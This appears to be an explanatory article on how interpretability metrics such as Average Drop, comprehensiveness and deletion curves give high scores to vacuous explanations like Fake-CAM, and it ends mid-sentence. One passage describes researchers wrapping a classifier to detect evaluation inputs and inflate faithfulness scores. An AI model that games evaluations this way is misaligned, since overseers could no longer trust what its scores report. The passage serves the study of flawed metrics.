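# How interpretability metrics reward vacuous explanations

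## What explanation metrics measure, and what makes an explanation vacuous

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained AI model arrives at its outputs. A neural network computes an answer from millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell why it gave that answer just by reading them. Researchers have built methods that produce explanations, such as a heatmap over an image, a written reason, or a label for one unit inside the network. Different methods often give different explanations of the same output, so researchers also need a way to grade explanations. An explanation metric is a rule for scoring an explanation's quality, usually based on both the explanation and the model.

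Several widely used metrics give high scores to vacuous explanations, from which a reader learns nothing new about the specific model being explained. How this happens depends on what the metric compares, which depends on the form of the explanation.

### Five forms of explanation

- A saliency map is a heatmap that gives every part of an input a number for its importance to the model's output. If a classifier labels a photograph "dog", the map might be bright over the muzzle and ears and dark over the lawn. Researchers usually score the map by blanking out the brightest pixels and measuring how far the model's confidence falls.
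- A rationale is a reason for one prediction, given as highlighted input words or as free text. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, cite a model that reads about a man leaning over a pickup truck, concludes that he is touching a truck, and adds that leaning over it implies touching it. The usual scores measure overlap with reasons that people wrote or, for highlighted words, what happens when those words disappear from the input.
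- A feature label is a short text that says what a feature responds to, a feature being a direction or unit inside a model that researchers take to stand for one concept. "Dogs" could be the label for a unit in an image model. The score measures how well the label predicts which inputs make the feature active. When a language model makes those predictions, the result is an auto-interpretability score.
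- A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers hold responsible for one task. In the small language model GPT-2, for example, some two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The usual test disables everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the behaviour survives.
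- An activation description puts into words the contents of an activation, the vector of numbers inside a model at one layer and one position while it processes an input. An activation verbalizer, a language model trained for this job, might write "the speaker is about to decline the invitation". A second model then tries to rebuild the vector from the words alone. The score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the squared error of the rebuilt activations divided by the squared error of always guessing the average activation. A perfect rebuild gets 1, and guessing the average gets 0.

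The removal tests for highlighted words subtract one confidence score from another. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which a model reads "I like this movie. The acting is great." and is 0.7 confident that the review is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 0.4. The difference, 0.3, is the explanation's comprehensiveness, and a high value suggests that the model needed those words. Sufficiency is the model's confidence on the highlighted words alone minus its confidence on the full text. If the highlighted words alone gave 0.65, sufficiency would be −0.05, which suggests that the model needed little else.

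### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop conflating plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Schuff and colleagues separate the two with a thought experiment. They take an explanation that is both faithful and plausible for system A, then replace A with a system B that decides in a different way. The unchanged explanation is as convincing as before, but it no longer describes the system.

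The difference matters most when someone acts on the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the attached explanation shows the model's reasoning. In that situation, a convincing explanation that misdescribes the model may be the worst kind.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject human judgment as a test of faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations has a similar problem. Annotators mark the words that ought to matter, so when a model is wrong for a strange reason, a faithful explanation will differ from their annotations.

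A measured benefit to users does not show that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, but every heatmap would misrepresent what the model relied on. Usefulness is therefore a separate property, which Sun (2026) lists as utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade whether or not the model was right.

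### Why researchers score a proxy

Explanations are harder to test than classifiers. A classifier's error rate is the share of labeled test images it gets wrong. To test an explanation in the same way, a researcher would need the correct explanation, which is generally unknown for a neural network. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023) call this the Challenge of Unverifiability in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, and they point out that if nobody can verify the explanation, nobody can verify its score either.

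Building a dataset with a known answer helps only partly. A researcher can make a coloured square decide the class, but the trained model may rely on something else, and then the "correct" explanation describes the dataset and not the model. Units in the last layer of an image classifier are one narrow exception, because training ties each unit to a known class. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses these units as test cases. Most units in the middle of a network have no known correct explanation.

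So researchers score a proxy, a property that they can measure and that they expect a faithful explanation to have. Each proxy brings an assumption with it. Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests of their day:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that decides similarly on similar inputs has reasoned similarly.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently.

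Deletion tests depend on the last of these, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought all three nearly impossible to satisfy fully. Hsia and colleagues stress another weakness of deletion tests. Text with words missing is unlike the model's usual input, so the model's confidence may drop mainly because the input is odd, not because the missing words were important.

According to Sun, it is still unclear in 2026 whether current tests of written explanations measure faithfulness, consistency between a model's own outputs, or something narrower.

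### Three kinds of vacuity

The simplest vacuous explanation rules nothing out. A heatmap that marks the whole image as important is like a textbook with every line highlighted, because neither picks out what matters. Explanations inform by ruling things out. The claim that a model used the ears and not the lawn would be wrong if the model had used the lawn, so anyone who believes the claim has a definite expectation about the model's behavior. An explanation compatible with everything the model might do doesn't change what anyone expects of it.

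Other explanations are specific enough but repeat what the reader already knows. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) used a request to a stranger at a library copier: "May I use the xerox machine, because I have to make copies?" Everyone at a copier has to make copies, so the reason adds no information. Langer et al. called such a reason "placebic", and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) applies the word to AI. In one of its examples, the user has just seen that a person should claim a US Social Security pension at 70, and the explanation restates this by saying that filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run. The informative version gives the person's long lifespan as the reason to wait for larger monthly payments.

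An explanation that repeats the whole input is just as empty, because it doesn't single out any words. A rationale that highlights only some of the words can still inform, even though they all come from the input, because the reader did not know which ones the method would choose.

An explanation can also fit its model well without carrying any information specific to that model. A horoscope that describes its reader as self-critical, sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved may be accurate about her, but it would also be accurate about her neighbour. Similarly, an explanation of a model can be one that would come out the same for a model that computes something else, such as an untrained one whose internal numbers are random. The other model has to compute something else for this to be a flaw, since two models that work alike should get the same explanation.

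These kinds overlap. The heatmap that is bright everywhere excludes nothing, and it also looks the same for every model.

### Vacuous, false, and null explanations

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode. The explanation "It refused because of your income" is false, and someone could in principle show this by raising the income in the application and finding that the model still refuses. The explanation "It refused after weighing the information in your application" is true but worthless, because it makes no prediction that an experiment could test. Shymanski and colleagues also treat random, misleading and false explanations separately from placebic ones.

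A single metric can reward both vacuous and false explanations, because it measures only a proxy. Suppose a loan application was refused because of the applicant's postcode, and a written explanation passes a test if it mentions the part of the input that decided the outcome. An explanation that quotes the whole application passes, because the application includes the postcode. "Your postcode counted in your favour" also passes, although the postcode counted against the applicant. Readers' ratings have the same weakness, because a fluent explanation can sound equally good whether it is empty or wrong.

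Researchers can test how exposed a metric is to this problem by using it to score a null explanation, which is an explanation they have deliberately made vacuous. Schuff and colleagues built one for a question-answering benchmark. Their system gives the correct answer and cites as evidence every sentence of its source material, which comes from ten Wikipedia articles.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) formalize the idea in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* for tests that compare what an explanation mentions with what influenced the prediction. They call a metric α-gameable if some model can reach the score α while the mentions are statistically independent of the influences. A good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when α is higher.

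A null explanation's score means little unless compared with the scores of real explanations. If the null scores 0.6 and real explanations score 0.9, the metric may still be useful, but if real explanations also score 0.6, it is not. Testing a metric with a null explanation is a sanity check. Any sound metric should give the null a low score, but a low score rules out only one fault, so it does not prove the metric sound.

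### The standard statistics, and what rare positives do to them

Many explanation metrics use the same formulas as classifier tests. A feature label, for example, in effect predicts which test inputs activate the feature (the positives) and which don't (the negatives).

- Recall is the share of the positives that the label covers.
- Precision is the share of the inputs covered by the label that are positives.
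- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the positives that the label gets right and the negatives that it gets right.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive gets a higher score than a random negative, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. (Image researchers also use "AUC" for the area under a deletion curve, which is a different quantity.)
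- Correlation, in Pearson's version, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together.

Suppose a feature is active on either 100 or 5,000 of 10,000 test inputs. A slightly broad label covers every input where the feature is active and 1% of the inputs where it is not. A null label, "anything", covers every input.

| Statistic | Slightly broad label, 100 active | Slightly broad label, 5,000 active | "Anything", 100 active | "Anything", 5,000 active |
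|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Precision | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.99 | undefined | undefined |

When only 100 inputs are positive, 1% of the negatives is 99 false alarms, about as many as the hits. Precision drops to a half, and F1 and correlation drop with it. Balanced accuracy and AUC stay at 0.995 because they treat positives and negatives separately, regardless of how many there are of each. The null label, "anything", always has perfect recall. Its F1 depends entirely on how common the positives are, and at 5,000 positives it equals the slightly broad label's F1 at 100. Its correlation is undefined because its prediction never varies. Plain accuracy is worse than any of these metrics, because a label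 that covers nothing is 99% accurate when the feature is active on 1% of inputs.

Researchers disagree about which of these behaviours is the fault. Oikarinen and colleagues want a score that falls when a label covers twice as many inputs as it should, even for a rarely active feature, and they advise against relying on balanced accuracy or AUC alone. Siegel and colleagues object instead to correlation, because it is affected by how rare the relevant cases are. Their tests insert a word into a model's input and check whether the explanation mentions the word when it changed the prediction. How rare such changes are depends mainly on which words the researcher inserts, so Siegel and colleagues propose a score based on AUC, which ignores the rarity. Both positions look right for their own setting, because how often a feature is active on ordinary inputs is a fact about the model and does not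 depend on how the test was built.

### When the score becomes the target

A flawed score does limited harm when researchers only glance at it, but more when they train on it or use it to choose between methods. If the score combines real quality with an error that favours some empty trait, such as length, then picking the top scorer out of a hundred candidates selects partly for length. If the candidates differ more in length than in quality, it selects mostly for length. Training repeats this kind of selection many thousands of times.

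Widening a label can never lower its recall. A labelling method trained on recall alone can therefore keep widening its labels without penalty until they are as broad as "anything", even if nobody intends it to.

The general pattern is Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Schuff and colleagues explain how this can undermine even a careful validation. Researchers may find that a score agrees with human judgement, but they can only test the systems that exist at the time. Developers then build new systems to raise the score, and the agreement may not hold for those systems.

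Hsia and colleagues reject the defence that such high scores are cheating and that honest researchers can be trusted to avoid them. They argue that a benchmark exists to get people to improve a score, and that a good one ensures that this effort produces something of value, as when lowering error on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet required real advances in computer vision. They do not think the search for such a measure of explanations is hopeless, since privacy researchers proposed and criticised several formal definitions before they arrived at differential privacy.

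## A heatmap that highlights the whole image

A heatmap that is bright everywhere gets an almost perfect result on two of the most common heatmap metrics. Both metrics come from work on class activation mapping (CAM), a family of methods for explaining image classifiers. An image network contains layers of pattern detectors, and each detector produces a coarse grid of numbers showing where in the picture its pattern occurs. A CAM method takes the grids from one late layer, weights each one for the class in question, adds them up, drops the negative values and stretches the result to the size of the picture. The methods differ mainly in how they calculate the weights. Grad-CAM uses gradients, which measure how much the class score would change if the numbers in a grid changed slightly. Score-CAM masks the picture with each grid in turn and uses the change in the network's confidence.

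### Average Drop and Average Increase

Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), in *Grad-CAM++*, proposed both scores to compare their new CAM method with Grad-CAM. For one picture, the procedure is:

1. Scale the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, and multiply each pixel of the picture by the heatmap's value at that spot. Pixels with a value of 1 stay as they were, and pixels with a value of 0 go blank.
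2. Run the network on the full picture and note its confidence Y in the class it predicts. Run it again on the masked picture and note its confidence O in the same class.
3. Compute the drop, max(0, Y − O) / Y, as a percentage. If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the drop is 50%. If confidence rises, the drop is 0.

Average Drop is the mean of these drops over a set of pictures, and lower is better. Average Increase is the percentage of pictures for which O is greater than Y, and higher is better.

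The reasoning is that hiding part of a picture usually lowers the network's confidence, but by less if the heatmap kept whatever mattered, whether the object or its surroundings. Confidence may rise if the hidden part was distracting. On the ImageNet validation pictures, Grad-CAM++ had an Average Drop of 36.84, compared with 46.56 for Grad-CAM, and an Average Increase of 17.05, compared with 13.42.

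Neither formula includes how much of the picture the heatmap keeps. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio et al., 2026) points out that adding irrelevant regions to a heatmap is unlikely to lower the network's confidence, because the network then receives more of the original picture. If the heatmap highlights the whole image, the network receives the original picture unchanged and its confidence doesn't drop at all.

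### Fake-CAM

Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) built a null explanation on this principle in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. For every picture and every network, their Fake-CAM is 1 everywhere except in the top-left pixel, where it is 0. They scored it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. On VGG-16, an older image network, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.15, while the best real method, Score-CAM, had 26.13. Fake-CAM's Average Increase was 45.51, against 24.75 for Score-CAM.

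The low drop is expected, but the high Average Increase depends on the blank pixel. Blanking one corner pixel slightly raises the network's confidence for some pictures and slightly lowers it for others, and Average Increase counts any rise, however small. If the map were all 1s, with no blank corner, the masked picture would be identical to the original, so O would always equal Y and Average Increase would be 0. Blanking a single irrelevant pixel therefore moves the null from the worst possible score to a better score than any real method gets on VGG-16.

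According to the paper's text, Fake-CAM beats the real methods on both scores for all six networks tested. The paper's table supports this for Average Drop, but for Average Increase it does so on only four of the six. Score-CAM has the higher Average Increase on ResNet-101 (47.93 against 43.98) and ResNeXt-101 (47.70 against 42.43). These exceptions do little to defend the metric, since an uninformative map still scores within six points of the best method.

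The flaw also makes real methods harder to compare. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++ has a far lower Average Drop than Grad-CAM (12.82 against 32.99), but its heatmaps are also about twice as bright on average, and we can't tell from the score how much of the difference comes from brightness. Brightness doesn't fully determine the score, though. On VGG-16, Score-CAM has a lower drop than Grad-CAM++ even though its heatmaps are less bright overall.

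### The same flaw in highlighted words

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the removal scores for highlighted words, have the same weakness, and a little algebra shows it. Write p(t) for the model's confidence, when it reads text t, in the label it predicted for the full text x. If a rationale highlights everything, the highlighted words are the full text and no words are left over, so:

- sufficiency = p(x) − p(x) = 0
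- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(empty text)

Highlighting the whole text gives a sufficiency of 0, because the model loses no confidence when it sees only the highlighted words. Another rationale can beat that score only by making the model more confident than it was on the full text. Comprehensiveness becomes the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on empty text. Another rationale can score higher only if the words it leaves out make the model less confident than empty text does. For a film-review classifier that is 0.95 confident on the full review and 0.5 confident on empty text, highlighting everything scores 0.45. Hsia and colleagues measured comprehensiveness between 0.18 and 0.38 for three real methods on film reviews, each highlighting a tenth of the text.

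Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, identified the whole text as the extreme case of a padded rationale that keeps both sufficiency and comprehensiveness high. Their version of sufficiency gives no credit for extra confidence, so the whole text gets the top score of 1. They also proposed normalising both scores by the gap p(x) − p(empty text), because a model that predicts "no personal attack" even for empty text makes an empty rationale look perfectly sufficient. This corrects for the model's bias, but it gives the whole text a perfect score on both measures, because its comprehensiveness before normalisation equals the gap they divide by. *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models* (2021) adopted the normalised scores.

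The usual defence is to fix the length of the explanation. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark of seven text datasets that uses these two scores. (It subtracts in the opposite order for sufficiency, so that low is good.) When a method gives every word a number, *ERASER* keeps only the top-scoring words, as many as human annotators highlighted on average for that dataset. Alternatively, it averages the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. Highlighting the whole text is then impossible, and if a method gives every word the same number, chance decides which words are kept. On film reviews, random highlights scored only 0.058 for comprehensiveness, against 0.187 for LIME, which estimates each word's importance by deleting words and watching the output. But someone other than the model then decides how long the explanation should be. If the prediction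 depended on one word, the explanation includes words that didn't matter, and if it depended on the tone of the whole review, the explanation leaves out most of the evidence.

Carton and Tan's group also proposed a test that doesn't fix the length of the highlight. It deletes a growing random share of the words from the highlight and plots how fast the scores fall. Sufficiency falls slowly if most of the highlighted words are padding, but also if they are relevant and redundant, such as five insults where one would be enough. The comprehensiveness curve helps separate these cases. It should fall slowly for padding and quickly for redundant words, since returning any one insult to the remaining text restores the prediction.

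Fixing the length doesn't protect the scores from a model built to exploit them. Hsia and colleagues trained a detector to tell apart complete texts, highlighted words alone, and texts with the highlighted words removed. They then wrapped a classifier so that it answered normally on complete texts, with full confidence on highlighted words alone, and with zero confidence on the remainder. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights covering a tenth of the text from 0.01 to 0.65, without changing the classifier's accuracy on ordinary reviews. Unmodified LIME scored 0.38.

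### A constant map is perfectly stable

Researchers also want explanations to be stable, since a heatmap that changes completely when a picture gets slightly noisier is hard to trust. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) measures this with max-sensitivity, which is the largest distance between the explanation of an input x and the explanation of any input y within a small distance r of x. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

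An explanation that is the same for every input has a max-sensitivity of exactly 0, the best possible score. Yeh and colleagues call this optimum a "vacuous constant explanation", so they pair max-sensitivity with a second score, infidelity, which measures how well the explanation predicts changes in the output. If the input changes by an amount I, the explanation Φ predicts that the output will change by the sum of each pixel's change times its importance. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes.

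A toy model with two pixels shows why a constant map gets a worse infidelity score than a correct one. The output is 3 times the first pixel, the second pixel has no effect, and both pixels are 1. The correct explanation, (3, 0), predicts a change of 3 from blanking the first pixel and 0 from blanking the second, so its infidelity is 0. A flat explanation, (1.5, 1.5), predicts a change of 1.5 each time. Both predictions are off by 1.5, so its infidelity is 1.5 squared, or 2.25.

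Moderate smoothing often improves both stability and fidelity. Averaging gradient heatmaps over slightly noisy copies of handwritten digits cut max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. But max-sensitivity alone is not a sound basis for ranking methods. On ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity in the comparison (0.04) had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), so a ranking by stability would have put it last.

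*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls both measures standard, and *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) treats lower max-sensitivity as greater robustness. The second paper also measures complexity as the entropy of the importance shares, which is highest when all features have equal shares. An explanation that gives every feature the same importance for every input gets the best possible stability score but the worst possible complexity score, so reporting both exposes it. But an explanation that gives all the importance to the same feature for every input gets the best possible score on both.

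### ADCC and the penalty for size

Poppi and colleagues' own repair for heatmaps is also a penalty for size. Their score, ADCC, combines three parts, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Coherency: mask the picture with its heatmap, compute a new heatmap for the masked picture, and correlate the two. They rescale the correlation to run from 0 to 1.
- Complexity: the average brightness of the heatmap. ADCC uses 1 − complexity, so smaller heatmaps score higher.
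- Average Drop, which enters as 1 − drop.

ADCC is the harmonic mean of the three, that is, 3 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The results for VGG-16, in percent, were:

| Method | Average Drop (low is good) | Average Increase | Coherency | Complexity (low is good) | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 0.15 | 45.51 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 66.42 | 5.92 | 69.20 | 15.65 | 53.52 |
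| Grad-CAM++ | 32.88 | 20.10 | 89.34 | 26.33 | 75.65 |
| Score-CAM | 26.13 | 24.75 | 93.83 | 20.27 | 81.66 |

Fake-CAM has perfect coherency because it produces the same map for every picture. Its ADCC is close to zero because ADCC is the harmonic mean of three parts, one of which is 1 − complexity. The pictures have 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels and Fake-CAM blanks one, so 1 − complexity is 1/50,176. The reciprocal, 50,176, is far larger than those of the other two parts, so the harmonic mean is 3 divided by roughly 50,178, or 0.006%, which rounds to 0.01%. An ordinary average of the three parts would still have put Fake-CAM, at about 67, ahead of a real method, Grad-CAM, at about 62.

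The repair works only against maps that are almost completely bright. Domeniconi and colleagues tried HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying an image by 0.5 only dims it, and networks often still recognise it. HalfCAM's complexity is a half, so with perfect coherency and no drop, its ADCC would be 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 75%, about what Grad-CAM++ gets on VGG-16. In tests on four networks, HalfCAM's ADCC scores were comparable to those of real methods. They propose replacing Average Drop in the formula with ROAD, a score based on removing pixels in order of importance. A flat map contains no useful order, and the new score, ARCC, is low for all the trivial maps they tried. ARCC takes more computation than ADCC.

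They also compared the metrics on images with a known answer, made by pasting coloured shapes onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* backgrounds. Average Drop agreed least with the known answer. Every class had the same mix of backgrounds, so only the shape was useful for classifying the images. They are therefore a fair test of whether a metric can detect an overly broad heatmap, but they can't show how much harm a size penalty does when a broad heatmap is correct.

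### When the network does use the whole picture

That penalty can be large. With perfect coherency and no drop, a heatmap with an average brightness of 20% gets an ADCC of 92, one at 50% gets 75, and one at 90% gets only 25. If one network identifies a ship by a watermark in the corner and another by the ship, the sea and the sky together, an accurate heatmap of the first will outscore an accurate one of the second. The score therefore depends on how the network works as well as on how good the explanation is.

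Real networks use context. *Opti-CAM* (Zhang, Torres and colleagues, 2023) used the human-drawn box around the object as if it were a heatmap. VGG-16's confidence dropped by 67.2% on average when it received only the inside of the box, and by 44.0% when it received only the background. Blank rectangles are unlike anything in the network's training data, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but a heatmap confined to the object would evidently leave out much of what the network relied on. *AgroVisNet* (2026) studies a network that diagnoses crop diseases from leaf photographs, and attributes Grad-CAM's good scores to the network gathering evidence from the whole leaf blade. A size penalty would lower the score of an accurate heatmap for such a network.

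If a network uses the whole image, an accurate heatmap looks nearly the same as Fake-CAM's, and no score computed from that one heatmap can distinguish them. The difference shows only when the image or the network changes, because a working method's heatmap then changes too, while Fake-CAM's stays the same.

### Average Gain

Zhang and colleagues introduced Average Gain to fix what they call "a fundamental flaw" in Average Drop and Average Increase without an explicit size penalty. It measures how much confidence rises, whereas Average Increase measures only how often it rises. When O is greater than Y, the gain is (O − Y) / (1 − Y), which is the rise in confidence as a share of the largest rise possible. Otherwise it is 0. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 is a gain of 50%, and a rise from 0.8 to 0.801 is a gain of 0.5%. Fake-CAM's many tiny rises therefore give it an Average Gain of only 0.6 on VGG-16,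 compared with 14.7 for Grad-CAM and 71.2 for the new method, Opti-CAM.

Opti-CAM's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the method chooses its weights for each picture to maximise the class score of the masked picture, which is very close to what Average Gain measures. That goal is also debatable. If a network is 0.7 confident because part of the picture counts against its answer, a heatmap that hides that part will raise its confidence and so improve Average Gain, although a full account of the decision would include the hidden part. A heatmap that correctly keeps nearly the whole picture can't raise confidence much, so Average Gain also penalises large heatmaps, though less directly than ADCC does.

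### Use of the old pair in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have known about Fake-CAM since 2021 but still report Average Drop and Average Increase. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) reports the lowest Average Drop and highest Average Increase on every dataset it covers, and presents these scores as evidence of faithfulness. It also describes its heatmaps as covering more of the target than an alternative's, but wider coverage tends to improve Average Drop whether or not the heatmap is more faithful. *Towards interpretable AI with quantum annealing feature selection* (2026) uses a lower Average Drop to validate its choice of which grids to keep.

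Most of the recent papers don't rely on the pair alone. *JAFAR* (2025) adds Average Gain and ADCC, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, lists the old pair next to ADCC and ROAD. *AgroVisNet* reports that none of its 200 test heatmaps was uniform or empty, which rules out a Fake-CAM but not a heatmap that is merely too broad. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports an average confidence drop of 97.40% for Grad-CAM++ and concludes that the method's sharper heatmaps leave out context the network uses. Average Drop alone would be weak evidence for this, since small heatmaps tend to score badly on it anyway. But Grad-CAM also did better than Grad-CAM++ when the researchers deleted and restored pixels in order of importance, and Fake-CAM does badly on the deletion half of that test.

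The flaw matters more when software designs the explanations. *Metric-Guided Synthesis for Class Activation Mapping* (Luque-Cerpa, Polgreen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches for new heatmap formulas to optimise whichever metric the user picks. If the user picks Average Drop, which does not reward narrow heatmaps over broad ones, only the limits on which formulas the system may try prevent it from producing something like Fake-CAM.

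## Deleting and inserting pixels in order of importance

Brightening a heatmap everywhere tends to improve its Average Drop. It does nothing for deletion and insertion, two other common heatmap scores, because these use only the order in which a heatmap ranks the pixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed both as an alternative to comparing heatmaps with boxes that people draw around objects. Deletion works as follows:

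1. Run the network on the full picture and note its confidence in the class it predicts.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels to a constant value, a fixed number at a time, and note the confidence after each step until the whole picture is blank.
3. Plot the confidence against the share of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

For deletion, a small area under the confidence curve is good because it means the model's confidence collapsed early. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy of the picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good.

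Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value because blurring a small region hardly lowers a good classifier's confidence, since the classifier can infer the missing detail from the surroundings. For insertion, they start from a blurred image because restoring pixels onto a constant background can create false evidence. If the restored pixels happen to form an oval, for example, the network may classify the image as a balloon. A blurred background makes this less likely, but it also gives every method a higher score.

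The filling therefore matters when comparing published numbers. For Grad-CAM on VGG-16, Petsiuk and colleagues report a deletion area of 10.9% and an insertion area of 61.5%, while Poppi and colleagues report 11.1% and 19.6%. The deletion areas nearly match, but the insertion areas differ by a factor of three, probably because the starting backgrounds differ.

### Only the order counts

Suppose a picture has four equal patches. Patch A adds 0.6 to the network's confidence, patch B adds 0.3, and patches C and D add nothing, for a total of 0.9. If a heatmap ranks A first and B second, deleting the patches in that order lowers the confidence from 0.9 to 0.3 and then to 0. Each step removes a quarter of the picture, so its area under the confidence curve is 0.25 times the average of the confidence before and after it. The first step contributes 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, the second contributes 0.25 ×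 0.15 = 0.0375, and the last two contribute nothing, so the total area is 0.1875.

A flat map gives all four patches the same importance, so the software has to break the ties. If it does so at random, the confidence falls in a straight line on average, and the area is 0.45.

| Order | Confidence as patches disappear | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (correct) | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1875 | 0.7125 |
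| Random, on average (flat map) | 0.9, 0.675, 0.45, 0.225, 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| C, D, B, A (worst) | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0 | 0.7125 | 0.1875 |

A perfectly flat map gets a chance-level score, a clear improvement on Average Drop. But a map with the weights 1.00, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.97 gets 0.1875, the best possible score, although it looks to a viewer as if it highlights everything. If the display stretches the colours between the lowest and highest weight, the viewer sees patch C as a third as important as A, when C does nothing. A map that makes A a hundred times as important as B also gets 0.1875, although the true ratio is two to one. Infidelity, the score that Yeh and colleagues paired with max-sensitivity, depends on the weights themselves, not just their order, so it can give these maps different scores.

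### Fake-CAM on both curves

Poppi and colleagues also ran these tests on Fake-CAM, their null heatmap that is bright everywhere except in one corner pixel. The results for VGG-16, in percent, were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 32.87 | 35.70 | 2.83 |
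| Grad-CAM | 11.12 | 19.56 | 8.44 |
| XGrad-CAM | 11.59 | 14.95 | 3.36 |
| Smooth Grad-CAM++ | 10.57 | 31.36 | 20.79 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 8.82 | 36.60 | 27.78 |
| Score-CAM | 9.52 | 47.00 | 37.48 |

On VGG-16, Fake-CAM does much worse than Grad-CAM on deletion, with an area about three times as large. But it beats three of the five real methods on insertion, so anyone who reported only insertion would conclude that an empty map explains the network better than Grad-CAM does. On the other five networks, Fake-CAM comes last on both scores.

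Insertion and deletion always rank maps the same way in the four-patch example, because the two areas in each row add up to 0.9. They can disagree on real networks because pixels interact. If a network can recognise a dog from either ear alone, inserting one ear restores the confidence, but deleting one ear barely lowers it.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) adds that deletion favours maps that pick out one important region sharply, because confidence then falls fastest. Insertion starts from almost nothing, so it favours more spread-out maps, which bring in secondary evidence early. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a benchmark for networks that outline objects, found the same tendency and avoids ranking methods by insertion alone. Deletion alone is safer against Fake-CAM, but it has the opposite bias.

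Subtracting one area from the other is a simple fix, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses the difference as its main score. In the four-patch example, a flat map gets 0. Fake-CAM gets between −2.1 and 2.8 on Poppi and colleagues' six networks. It comes last on all of them, although on VGG-16 it is only half a point behind XGrad-CAM. The difference still depends only on the pixel order and the fillings.

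### The out-of-distribution objection

Hsia and colleagues' objection to deleting words also applies to deleting pixels. A photograph with half its pixels painted grey is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the network's training data, and that alone may lower the network's confidence.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures with the average colour, which cut the accuracy of a network trained on ordinary pictures from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on pictures altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information needed for the task was still there, but the original network couldn't use it.

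Their fix is ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It uses a method's heatmaps to blank the top-ranked pixels in every training and test picture, trains a new network from scratch on the altered pictures, and measures that network's accuracy. If accuracy drops a lot, the method found pixels that mattered. Three standard methods, including plain gradients, appeared to work without retraining, but with retraining they did no better than random rankings and mostly did worse. Two methods that combine gradients from several noisy copies of a picture, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random.

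ROAR has costs of its own:

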